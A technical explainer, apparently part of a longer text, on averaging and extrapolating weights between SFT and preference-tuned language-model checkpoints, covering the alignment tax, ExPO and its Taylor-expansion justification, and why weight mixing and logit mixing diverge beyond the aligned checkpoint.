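An aligned model is fine-tuned from an SFT checkpoint, just as one of the two models in WiSE-FT is fine-tuned from the other, and the alignment tax resembles CLIP's loss of accuracy on sketches. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried the same remedy, averaging the two models' weights. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts to get θ0, then tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the current model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected responses.

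As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while scores on commonsense questions rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit the damage: stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small number of added parameters, training the model to keep its outputs close to θ0's, and averaging θ0 with θ1. All of them recovered some of the lost ability but lowered the reward. At the same reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods.

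They also tried mixing pretraining text into the RLHF data, using up to four times the amount of RLHF data. This beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on commonsense questions or translation. Even the largest amount they added was a tiny fraction of the original pretraining text, and it probably contained few examples of many abilities.

Lin and colleagues trained models with PPO at KL strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that averaging weights gave a much better trade-off than raising the penalty. In the interpolation range, then, weight mixing may do better than the retraining that logit mixing is meant to imitate. Three strengths on one small model are weak evidence, however, particularly as the PPO runs were unstable and the model collapsed at strengths below 0.05.

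To explain why averaging works, they analyse a simplified classifier. Suppose each of two models relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p, and the models have m features in common. If the two tasks are similar, the accuracy of a single model increases with (1 − p)√n, and that of the average with

(1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + m)

If the models have no features in common, this is (1 − p)√(2n), the same as one model with twice as many features would achieve. The average does no better than the separate models if they have all their features in common or if the tasks are unrelated.

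Lin and colleagues reason that chatting and translating are most alike in the lowest layers, which handle features such as word meanings. When they averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers and kept the aligned weights elsewhere, both the reward and the test scores went up. They therefore developed a variant that divides the layers into three blocks and picks a separate mixing coefficient for each, keeping the average of the three coefficients fixed.

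Applying this variant to Zephyr-7b and its SFT checkpoint raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model, from 8.10% to 9.32%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23, while commonsense accuracy barely changed (66.34 to 66.55). A second Zephyr model, built on Gemma, gained 1.3 points in reading comprehension but only 0.2 in win rate. These gains are small, and because they come from the three-block variant, they are weak evidence of how much plain averaging would have achieved on these models.

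Results on newer language models are mixed. Alignment tends to damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between pretrained and instruction-tuned weights, usually along an arc instead of a straight line. The resulting models were more accurate than both originals and recovered much of the lost calibration. The interpolation covers all of post-training, not just preference tuning. Model soups did not substantially improve calibration, which makes sense if the pretrained model is the better-calibrated one, since soups leave it out.

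*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a very small language model whose developers mixed the weights from before and after SFT. The average over six benchmarks was 0.4141 before SFT, 0.4137 after it and 0.4150 at λ = 0.875. But at λ = 0.75 it was 0.4133, lower than before or after SFT, so the variation is probably mostly noise. The developers consider the gain too small to show a general benefit, and used mixing as a safeguard that takes little compute against releasing a worse model.

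*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) averaged reward models with the pretrained model they started from, and this mostly failed. Scaling the fine-tuning update down to 75% helped somewhat in one setting, but smaller coefficients made the models much worse on both their training data and new data. One likely reason is that the pretrained model had not yet learned to judge responses, so moving back towards it removed that skill. An SFT checkpoint is a better model to average with because it can already hold a conversation.

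### Why these results do not support extrapolation

WiSE-FT, model soups and Lin and colleagues' averaging all keep λ, or the weight on each model, between 0 and 1. The papers claim that some model between the endpoints is a good compromise, and sometimes better than either endpoint. Linear mode connectivity is also defined only between the endpoints, so a barrier of zero is compatible with any behaviour beyond λ = 1.

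The usual explanations for the gains from averaging even count against extrapolating past λ = 1. If accuracy is a concave function of λ, the curve lies on or below the straight line through any two of its points once λ is past both. WiSE-FT's average accuracy on the shifted test sets was 76.9% at λ = 0.5 and 68.6% at λ = 1, so it could be at most 60.3% at λ = 1.5. The same calculation gives at most 85.6% on ImageNet, below the 86.2% at λ = 1. Extrapolation also gives the zero-shot model a negative coefficient, which in the last-layer case means subtracting its logits on the images where it is more reliable.

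Kiss and colleagues took pairs of independently trained image classifiers, rearranged the neurons to match, and moved one network's weights a tenth of the way towards the other's. Accuracy rose by 0.18 points on average in networks 16 times as wide as usual. They then reversed the direction for a random half of the weights, moving those away from the second network by the same amount, and accuracy fell by 0.08 points. Full extrapolation would reverse the direction for all the weights.

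Extrapolation may still bring gains on a different measure. Lin and colleagues generally found that interpolating back towards the SFT checkpoint lowered the reward, so the reward may still be rising at λ = 1. A further step could then raise it while also increasing the alignment tax. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a case where the tax did grow. Training with rewards from a judge had removed much of the model's ability to find answers in a given passage. Averaging the weights equally with those of the parent checkpoint recovered 41% of the drop across four benchmarks, and distillation, which requires more training, recovered 84%. Extrapolating past the judge-trained checkpoint made the drop 36% larger. On the English benchmark, the score had originally fallen by 38 points, and extrapolation lowered it by another 23.

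## Extrapolating weights past the aligned checkpoint

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tried extrapolating the weights past the aligned checkpoint and found that this usually raised scores on chat benchmarks. Their method, ExPO, needs only the two checkpoints and a reward model to choose the step size. The benchmark figures below come from the final version of the paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), because some numbers changed before publication.

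### Solving for a better model

Averaging the weights of two related models often gives a model that performs somewhere between them. ExPO applies this observation backwards. Suppose that the aligned checkpoint is itself an average of the SFT checkpoint and some better model θ2 that nobody has trained:

θ1 = (1 − t)θ0 + tθ2, with t between 0 and 1

Solving for the unknown model gives

θ2 = θ0 + (θ1 − θ0)/t

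so λ = 1/t and α = 1/t − 1. If the aligned checkpoint lies halfway to the better model, for instance, then α = 1.

The algebra does not show that θ2 is a good model, because θ1 lies between θ0 and every point beyond θ1 on the line, including the bad ones. WiSE-FT provides a counterexample. Extrapolating with α = 1 from CLIP through an equal mixture of CLIP and the fine-tuned model would produce the fine-tuned model, which did worse than the mixture.

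Whether a better model exists on the line, and how far along, is therefore something to find out by trial. The search goes as follows:

1. Pick a value of α and build the extrapolated model.
2. Generate responses to 1,000 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with preference labels from GPT-4.
3. Score the responses with a reward model (RM-Mistral-7B), and keep the α with the highest average score.

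The search for α needs fairly small steps. For one model, α = 0.5 was the best value, and α = 0.6 was worse than not extrapolating.

### Results on partly trained and released models

In their controlled experiments, Zheng and colleagues started from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and ran the same DPO training for 10%, 20% or 40% of the full 478 steps. They used the released Zephyr model as the fully trained one. They extrapolated each model and compared the results on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers. The SFT checkpoint scored 8.7%.

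| Share of DPO steps | Best α | DPO model | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating from a model trained for only 20% of the run gave a better model than completing the run. Extrapolation also improved the fully trained model. The 20% model's raw win rate rose even more, from 8.6% to 22.7%, partly because its answers got longer.

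ExPO probably does more than predict where the training run was heading. If the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, α = 2.5 would have taken the 20% model to where the run was after 70% of its steps. But the extrapolated model beat the model from the end of the run, so it probably reached weights that the run never did. The 40% model also gained much less than the 20% model, which we would not expect if ExPO were only forecasting the same run. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the later steps taught the model shortcuts, such as writing longer answers, and that these made the extrapolation direction worse. With 805 instructions and apparently one training run per setting, a difference of a point or two between rows could be chance, but a gain of 8.4 points is hard to explain that way.

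The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, because the researchers tuned α on held-out prompts but took the full run's settings as they were. In the 2024 preprint, they did try raising the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data) when training on 20% of the preference data. Both changes raised the reward, but less than extrapolating from the model trained with the original settings. Extrapolating from the more heavily trained models also gave lower peak rewards than extrapolating from the original one. Retraining at a lower KL strength would be another natural comparison, especially when choosing between ExPO and logit mixing.

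ExPO also improved twelve released models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters: two Zephyr models, three Tülu 2 models, three InternLM2 models, two Starling models, one from Snorkel and one based on Llama 3. Their developers had used various forms of DPO and RLHF. The largest gains were 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.37 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, though an early version of the paper gave the MT-Bench figure as 0.66. These are useful improvements for a method that involves no training, but most models gained less than 0.37 points on MT-Bench.

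The best α was 0.5 for seven of the twelve models. This was the largest value in the search, so a larger α might have helped them more. *PEO* (2025) extrapolates models tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness. It searched values up to 2.0 and chose 0.75 and 0.50 for its two extrapolation weights, with both an older and a newer Llama model.

All of this evidence comes from two benchmarks graded by versions of GPT-4, and GPT-4 also supplied the labels used to train Zephyr. The results show that moving the weights further in the direction learned from GPT-4's labels raises the scores GPT-4 gives. They don't measure how much people would like the resulting model. Zheng and colleagues also found that the alignment tax on other tasks can grow.

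### The first-order argument

Zheng and colleagues justify the method with a Taylor expansion. Let ω(θ) be the alignment score of a model with weights θ, for example its average reward on held-out prompts, and let Δ = θ1 − θ0. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly straight, so

ω(θ0 + λΔ) ≈ ω(θ0) + λ ∇ω(θ0)·Δ

where ∇ω(θ0)·Δ is the slope of the score at θ0 in the direction of Δ. Setting λ = 1 shows that the slope is about ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), which is positive if the tuning worked. At λ = 1 + α the expansion then gives

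ω(θ2) ≈ ω(θ1) + α(ω(θ1) − ω(θ0))

and the extrapolated model beats the aligned one. Taken literally, this formula would let the score rise for ever. To get a believable conclusion from it, we need three premises:

1. The whole step from θ0 to θ2 is small enough for the score to change almost in a straight line.
2. At θ1, the score is still rising in the direction of Δ.
3. Training stopped short of the weights with the best score.

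The preference-tuning step is small, as measured by weight distance. Zheng and colleagues calculated the distance between corresponding weight matrices of the Zephyr checkpoints (the square root of the sum of squared differences). It was 0.9882 between the pretrained and SFT checkpoints and 0.0357, about 28 times less, between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. They attribute the small change to the KL penalty, low learning rates, short training, and preference tuning typically adding no new knowledge.

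Distance in weight space is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) took the changes that post-training had made to the weights of Llama 3 8B and multiplied some by one factor and the rest by another. Assigning the factors at random left accuracy on GSM8K at about 76%. Assigning them by the sign of the product of each weight's change and the loss gradient reduced accuracy to below 1% at five of the six settings tested.

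A better test is whether the score follows a straight line. Zheng and colleagues found favourable evidence for this between the checkpoints. They interpolated the weights of several open models, scored the results with two reward models, and found that the reward rose steadily from θ0 to θ1. Beyond θ1, we can use their published rewards on the AlpacaEval instructions to compare the gain the formula predicts with the gain they measured.

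| Share of DPO steps | α | Predicted gain in reward | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 4.40 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.20 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The formula gets the sign of the gain right but always overestimates its size, and its prediction for the fully trained model is more than twice the measured gain. It also doesn't show where the useful range of α ends. Its prediction is most accurate for the 40% model, yet that model did best at α = 0.5 and was worse at α = 0.6 than with no extrapolation.

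**Is the score still rising at θ1?** The Taylor argument uses the slope at θ0, but what matters to someone extrapolating is the slope from θ1 onwards. Tang and colleagues start from an identity that has it in the right place. Applied to the alignment score, it is

ω(θ2) − ω(θ1) = α ∫ ∇ω(θ1 + sαΔ)·Δ ds

with s running from 0 to 1. In words, the gain is α times the average slope over the extra step. They estimate the average from a few points along the step, and conclude that extrapolation as such is not the key to ExPO's success. Depending on the sign of the average slope, a developer should sometimes extrapolate and sometimes interpolate. Their starting point is the pretrained model, not an SFT checkpoint, so this is no direct test of ExPO, but the point applies to any pair.

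The premise that the score is still rising at θ1 is easy to test. If a very short extra step lowers the score on held-out prompts, the premise is false. It failed in one controlled run, where the model was trained on preference data biased towards long answers and even α = 0.1 brought no improvement. The result also depends on which score is used. Zephyr's preference tuning cut its GSM8K score by about two thirds, so for arithmetic the best point on the line probably lies before θ1.

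The slope in the direction of Δ sums contributions from all the layers, and some of these may be negative even when the total is positive. ExPO uses the same α for every layer, so it amplifies any harmful changes along with the helpful ones. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues left separate α values for different parts of the model to future work. Lin and colleagues' three-block variant uses separate values for interpolation, but its gains on Zephyr were small.

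**Did training stop short?** If θ1 had the best possible score, the slope there would be zero in every direction and no small step could help. Zheng and colleagues take the improvement in fully trained models as a sign that these models "may not be fully optimized". There is another explanation. At the maximum of the KL-penalised objective, the slopes of the reward and the penalty balance:

slope of reward = β · slope of KL divergence

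Moving further from the SFT checkpoint normally increases the divergence, so the reward is still rising too. ExPO could therefore raise the reward even after a run that converged perfectly, because the penalty limits the reward that training reaches. On this reading, ExPO undoes part of the penalty, roughly as logit mixing does at λ above 1.

Training to convergence at several KL strengths could separate the two explanations. If unfinished training is the cause, the gains from extrapolation should vanish at convergence at every strength. If the penalty is the cause, they should remain, and shrink as β gets smaller. The existing evidence slightly favors unfinished training. *Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback* (2024) applied the same extrapolation after each of two rounds of DPO on a video model. Every α from 0.1 to 0.5 helped after the first round, but after the second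 the gains were smaller and depended on choosing α well. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the best α also fell as training went on, but this is weaker evidence because a longer run produces a longer Δ, so the same distance in weight space corresponds to a smaller α.

### Pairs for which it fails

In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues also tried ExPO, with α from 0.1 to 0.5, on four pairs of models in which the second was not a preference-tuned version of the first.

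| θ0 | θ1 | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | pretrained model and SFT model | reward fell |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SFT models from different bases | prone to collapse |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106 | separate SFT models, same base | no benefit |
| Gemma 7B IT | Gemma 1.1 7B IT | separate RLHF models, same base | no benefit |

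The models with different bases collapse, as expected from work on linear mode connectivity. The OpenChat and Gemma results are more informative. In these pairs, the second model may well be better than the first, but it did not start from the first one's weights (a guess for Gemma, since Google did not disclose the details). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the score then peaks somewhere on the line between the two models and is already falling at θ1. So ω(θ1) > ω(θ0) is not enough for ExPO to work. Starting θ1 from θ0's weights matters because it makes a steady rise in the score between them more likely.

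Zheng and colleagues explain their result for the pretrained model and its SFT version by saying that SFT does not optimise for human preference. That seems right, but it concerns how they scored the models more than which pair of models they used. They tested only one such pair, and scored it with a reward model for chat preferences. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) extrapolated from pretrained models through seven SFT models and found a coefficient that improved overall performance for each of them. For four of the seven, every coefficient tried improved it. Where SFT had improved performance, performance rose further and then fell as the coefficient grew.

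Extrapolation can also work outside preference tuning. In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on small datasets for two epochs, then extrapolated the weights from the first epoch's checkpoint through the second's. With DeepSeek 7B, accuracy rose from 64.78% to 65.42% on legal questions and from 57.22% to 58.89% on logic puzzles, but fell by 0.17 points on maths, or about one problem in a test set of 659. With Qwen2 1.5B, it rose on all three tasks, by 0.60 to 1.32 points. These gains are far smaller than those of the partly trained Zephyr models. Tao and colleagues also combined weight and logit extrapolation by mixing the logits of the weight-extrapolated model with those of the fine-tuned one. This raised DeepSeek's average over the three tasks from 50.48% to 50.79%.

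### Directions and barriers in weight space

A recent study appears at first to threaten ExPO's premises. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared what six training losses do to the weights of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A stronger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and an automatic check marked each solution right or wrong. The losses were:

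- SFT on all the solutions
- RFT, which is SFT on the correct ones only
- RIFT, which weights each solution by its reward
- DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token
- offline GRPO, which weights each solution by how its reward compares with the average for the same problem
- DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution

They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them, here to the attention matrices.

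The cosine between two weight changes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. SFT, RFT and RIFT changed the weights in nearly the same direction (cosines of about 0.97). Offline GRPO had a cosine of about 0.74 with that group, and DFT about 0.55. DPO's cosine with the group was only about 0.06, and its change was about 13 times smaller than the group's. The geometry was similar in a second model, Llama 3.2 3B.

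Nikolich and colleagues also mixed the weights of the RIFT and DPO models and reported a sharp loss barrier between them. If there were a similar barrier between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO model trained from it, the score could not follow a straight line and the Taylor argument would fail.

The right angle does not weaken that argument, because ExPO moves along the change that preference tuning made, regardless of which way SFT had moved the weights before. ExPO works for Zephyr, which seems to have a right angle too. The distance from Zephyr's pretrained checkpoint to its DPO checkpoint is 0.9889, and Pythagoras's theorem applied to the two shorter distances gives 0.9888. This match is only a rough check, because the published distances look like averages over many matrices. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

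A low cosine also doesn't mean that two models behave differently. When Nikolich and colleagues ran SFT twice at DPO's learning rate, changing only the random seed, the cosine between the two weight changes was 0.07. Interpolating between runs with different seeds revealed no barrier. The SFT and DPO runs shared a seed, so the seed doesn't explain the angle between them. Part of the angle may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower for DPO. Two SFT runs that differed only by a tenfold change in learning rate had a cosine of about 0.55.

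The right angle between the SFT and preference-tuning updates may help explain why extrapolating from a pretrained model through an SFT model did not raise the preference reward. That step amplifies what SFT did, and the change made by preference tuning may have almost no component in that direction. The small DPO update also fits the premise of a small step, although DPO had about 40 times fewer training examples than the other methods.

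The evidence for the barrier is unconvincing. The loss in this test measures how improbable the correct final answer is immediately after the question, with no reasoning in between. The reported loss rises from 2.25 for the RIFT model, through 3.82 and 7.06 at points between the two models, to 8.64 for the DPO model. A barrier should have a higher loss than both models, but the highest reported loss is the DPO model's own. Yet the DPO model solved 93.5% of the GSM8K problems, more than any of the other five models. It writes long solutions before answering, which makes an immediate answer improbable. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that length inflates the loss, but still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution.

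The two ends of this line are also separately trained models, like the OpenChat and Gemma pairs on which ExPO failed. ExPO would instead follow the line from the starting model to the DPO model. Nikolich and colleagues did not report the loss along that line, but they measured accuracy at both ends in a second set of runs. The starting model solved 94.0% of GSM8K and the DPO model 94.2%, while SFT lowered the score to 87.6%. DPO therefore beat the other methods on this test mostly by preserving the starting model's already high accuracy. Because DPO training barely changed the score, the Taylor argument predicts almost no gain from extrapolating further.

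## Why equal steps in weights and in logits give different policies

The Taylor argument for ExPO uses only the first-order term, and weight mixing and logit mixing are equivalent to first order. They first differ in the second-order term, which is small between the two checkpoints and grows quickly beyond the aligned one.

### The second-order gap

Take one context and one token, and write Δ for θ1 − θ0 as before. Let g(t) be the token's logit in a network with weights θ0 + tΔ, so that g(0) is the SFT logit h0 and g(1) is the aligned logit h1. Near θ0,

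g(t) ≈ h0 + mt + ½κt²

where m is the slope of the logit at θ0 in the direction of Δ, and κ is its curvature in that direction:

κ = Δᵀ ∇²f(θ0) Δ

Here ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights. Weight mixing gives g(λ), which is about

h0 + mλ + ½κλ²

Logit mixing uses only the two endpoints. Setting t = 1 shows that h1 − h0 is about m + ½κ, so logit mixing gives about

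h0 + mλ + ½κλ

The slope terms are identical, and subtracting leaves

weight mixing − logit mixing ≈ κ · λ(λ − 1)/2

On a graph of the logit against λ, weight mixing follows the curve g, and logit mixing follows the straight line through the curve's points at λ = 0 and λ = 1. If g bends gently, it stays close to the line when λ is between 0 and 1 and moves away from it outside that range.

| λ | λ(λ − 1)/2 | Share of the gap from curvature beyond θ1 |
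|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 80% |

Between the checkpoints, the factor never exceeds 0.125 in magnitude, so averaging weights and averaging logits give similar results unless the logits curve strongly. Under extrapolation, the factor exceeds 0.125 once λ passes about 1.21. The gap is eight times as large at λ = 2 as at the midpoint, and 80 times as large at λ = 5. Finding that the two kinds of averaging are interchangeable is therefore weak evidence about extrapolation.

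The factor is exact if the logit is a quadratic function of t. Otherwise the curvature changes along the line, and its value at every point matters. In their paper on model soups, Wortsman and colleagues give an exact integral for λ between 0 and 1. For λ above 1, the same calculation gives a gap of

(λ − 1) ∫ t · g″(t) dt + ∫ (λ − t) · g″(t) dt

where g″(t) is the curvature at t, the first integral runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to λ. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap comes from the second integral when the curvature is constant. At λ = 5, most of the gap depends on a stretch of weight space beyond the aligned checkpoint, about which the two checkpoints provide no direct information.

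The curvature κ also depends on the length of the step. Halving Δ roughly halves the change in the logits but divides κ by four, so a short preference-tuning step such as Zephyr's helps keep the results of the two operations similar. A larger λ can cancel this advantage. For the model that had completed 10% of its DPO steps, Zheng and colleagues' best α was 8.0, or λ = 9, where the factor multiplying κ is 36. If that model had moved a tenth as far as the full run in the same direction, its κ would be a hundredth of the full run's, and the gap would be about the same as at λ = 1.5 on the full run.

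### Two cases with two weights

We now add a second token, whose logit is always 0, to the earlier network with weights a and b and logit ab. The first token's logit is exactly quadratic along any straight line in weight space, and κ is twice the product of the changes in a and b.

In the first case, tuning moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.3), and the logit rises from 1 to 1.56. At λ = 2, logit mixing gives 1 + 2 × 0.56 = 2.12. Weight mixing gives a network with weights 1.4 and 1.6 and a logit of 2.24, which is 0.12 higher. The formula gives this gap exactly, since the curvature is 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the factor is 1. The gap makes little difference to the policy, as the first token has a probability of 89.3% under logit mixing and 90.4% under weight mixing.

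In the second case, tuning moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.7), and the logit falls from 1 to 0.84. At λ = 5, logit mixing gives a logit of 1 − 5 × 0.16 = 0.2. Weight mixing gives weights of 2 and −0.5, which produce a logit of −1.0. The first token is still more likely than the second under logit mixing, with a probability of 55%, but its probability is only 27% under weight mixing.

| λ | First case, logits | First case, weights | Second case, logits | Second case, weights |
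|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.265 | 0.92 | 0.935 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

At λ = 5, the gap is 1.2 in both cases. In the first case, it only raises the probability of an already dominant token from 97.8% to 99.3%. In the second, the more likely token changes at λ = 3.33 under weight mixing, where b reaches zero, and at λ = 6.25 under logit mixing, so the two methods favor different tokens everywhere between those values. At the midpoint, where averaging experiments are usually done, the methods differ by 0.015 in both cases, which is too little to notice.

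Attention and the stacking of layers both multiply weights together, so a transformer has many terms like ab. Some raise a given logit and others lower it, so their sum could be small, but finding out requires measuring it.

### How a gap in the logits changes behaviour

A gap that is the same for every token does not change the policy. For small gaps, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is about half the variance of the gap across tokens, weighted by token probability. The variance grows with the square of λ(λ − 1)/2. If the curvatures and probabilities stayed the same, moving from λ = 0.5 to λ = 2 would multiply the divergence by 64.

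Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how a small shift in the logits changes the share of responses that count as aligned. They use it to study training, but it applies to any small shift, including the gap between weight mixing and logit mixing. To first order, each context contributes

P(context) · p(1 − p) · Σ (q⁺(i) − q⁻(i)) · δ(i)

where P(context) is the probability that the model generates the text so far, and p is the probability that a response continuing from it ends up aligned. The distribution q⁺ gives the next token in continuations that end up aligned, q⁻ gives it in those that don't, and δ(i) is the shift in the logit of token i. The total change is the sum over all contexts, averaged over prompts.

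The sum over tokens is zero if the shift does not favour the tokens that lead to aligned responses over the others. Even if it does, the factor p(1 − p) makes the effect small when p is close to 0 or 1. In the two-token example, if the first token counts as the aligned response, a gap of 0.12 adds about 3 percentage points when p is 0.5 and about 1 point when p is 0.9. Weighting by P(context) gives early tokens more influence, since every response passes through the first position but few pass through any particular later context. For a refusal, the gap on the first few tokens will usually matter most.

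### Networks that are nearly linear in their weights

Weight mixing and logit mixing give the same logits at every λ if the network's logits are linear in the weights that training changed. They give the same policy even if the logits curve along the line, as long as the curvature is equal for all tokens. Training only the last layer, as in the simpler version of WiSE-FT, makes the logits exactly linear in the changed weights. Preference tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so whether the two methods agree depends on whether the change is small enough for the network to behave as if it were linear.

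Researchers test this by linearising the model. They train it in the ordinary way to obtain Δ, then replace the network's output by the first-order expansion

f(θ0) + Δ · ∇f(θ0)

and check whether this does as well as the trained network. If so, training stayed in the linear regime, also known as the kernel regime. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, the product ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), which determines how much a training step on one input x′ changes the output for another input x. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, under suitable conditions, this kernel stays fixed throughout training and the linear expansion becomes exact.

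Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran this test on RoBERTa-base, an older language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, each phrased as a blank to fill, with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, meaning that the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel changed by less than a set amount. They chose both thresholds by hand.

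Half is a low bar for anyone who wants to extrapolate. Suppose that linearising recovers a fraction r of the change in a logit and that the curvature is constant. Then the slope m is r(h1 − h0), and the gap between the two methods is

λ(λ − 1)(1 − r)(h1 − h0)

With r = 0.5 and λ = 2, the gap equals the whole change that tuning made. Logit mixing moves the logit twice as far as tuning did, and weight mixing three times as far. Even with r = 0.9, weight mixing at λ = 5 moves the logit seven times as far as tuning did, against five times for logit mixing. (Malladi and colleagues measured recovered accuracy and not recovered logits, so this translation is rough.)

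Their theory gives some reason to expect kernel behaviour in preference tuning. It predicts this behaviour when the starting model can nearly do the task already, so that training needs to change little. Tasks with awkward prompts, such as one whose prompt was a single colon, tended to fail the test. An SFT checkpoint, by contrast, can already hold a conversation. Preference tuning also uses low learning rates, which helps. On a news classification task, a kernel solution existed, but the learning rates that worked best for ordinary fine-tuning took the model out of the linear regime. However, preference tuning commonly uses thousands of examples and has to change whole responses, and Malladi and colleagues tested only the choice among a few labels.

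In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image network, in three sizes, on each of eight classification tasks. They found that the linearised models were much less accurate than the fine-tuned ones, and concluded that fine-tuning had left the linear regime.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly in how much curvature their standards for linearity allow. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also added up the weight changes from all eight tasks, and reported the combined model's accuracy both in absolute terms and as a share of the separate models' accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough accuracy for the separate models. For the smallest network, it is about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70% after linearising, from a starting point of 48%. Linearising thus kept about half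 of the improvement in the smallest network and, by the same estimate, 54% and 61% in the larger ones. The two larger networks would have met Malladi and colleagues' threshold for linearity.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested coefficients above 1. They added the weight changes from two tasks, each multiplied by its own coefficient, and counted how often the second change altered predictions on the first task's images. This happened rarely near the starting weights, but more often when both coefficients were above 1. The linearised models had a larger region with little interference. A network's outputs can respond non-linearly to each weight change even when the two tasks don't interfere, so the result does not directly measure the gap between weight and logit extrapolation. But it suggests that non-linearity increases beyond the range that training covered.

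The most optimistic claim is a conjecture by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model act approximately as linear maps from weights to features (each layer's outputs). They fine-tuned one pretrained model on different tasks and interpolated the weights of pairs of the resulting models. At each layer, the interpolated model's features were often close to the same interpolation of the two fine-tuned models' features.

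Their observation is weaker evidence for that conjecture than it looks, because they interpolated. At the midpoint the gap is only an eighth of the curvature, so the features can match well there even if the map is clearly curved. If the features differ by 2% of some reference size at the midpoint and the curvature is constant, they will differ by 16% at λ = 2 and by 160% at λ = 5. With a linear map, the difference would not grow this way, and testing for that growth requires going beyond the endpoints.

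None of these three papers compares an SFT checkpoint with a model preference-tuned from it. Huang and colleagues rely on a related assumption for language models, that the relative structure of the tangent kernel stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The support they cite comes from supervised fine-tuning of base models over limited training runs, so it does not show whether the assumption holds for preference tuning, let alone for weights beyond the end of training.

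A developer can measure the curvature for a particular pair of checkpoints by averaging their weights and comparing the resulting model's logits with the average of the two checkpoints' logits on a set of prompts. If the curvature is constant, multiplying this difference by −8 predicts the gap at λ = 2. The developer can test that assumption by checking whether the gaps at λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75 are each three quarters of the gap at the midpoint. Even if they are, the curvature could still change past the aligned checkpoint.

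### Which method has the lower loss

Wortsman and colleagues wanted to know when a soup would do as well as a logit ensemble, which averages the outputs of the same models. For a pair of models and λ between 0 and 1, they derived

loss of weight mixing − loss of logit mixing ≈ λ(1 − λ)/2 · (V − L″)

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct label. L″ is the second derivative of the weight-mixed model's loss with respect to λ. V is the variance of h1 − h0 across labels under the weight-mixed model's probabilities, averaged over the inputs.

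The derivation starts by multiplying the logit gap by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which gives the difference in loss to first order. By the chain rule, the loss can curve because the softmax is curved and because the logits curve as the weights change. V is an estimate of the softmax's contribution, so L″ − V is an estimate of the logits' contribution.

If the loss is convex along the line and lowest somewhere between the models, L″ is positive and favours weight mixing. V is never negative and favours logit mixing, but it is small if the two models have similar logits or if the weight-mixed model puts nearly all its probability on one label, which leaves little variance.

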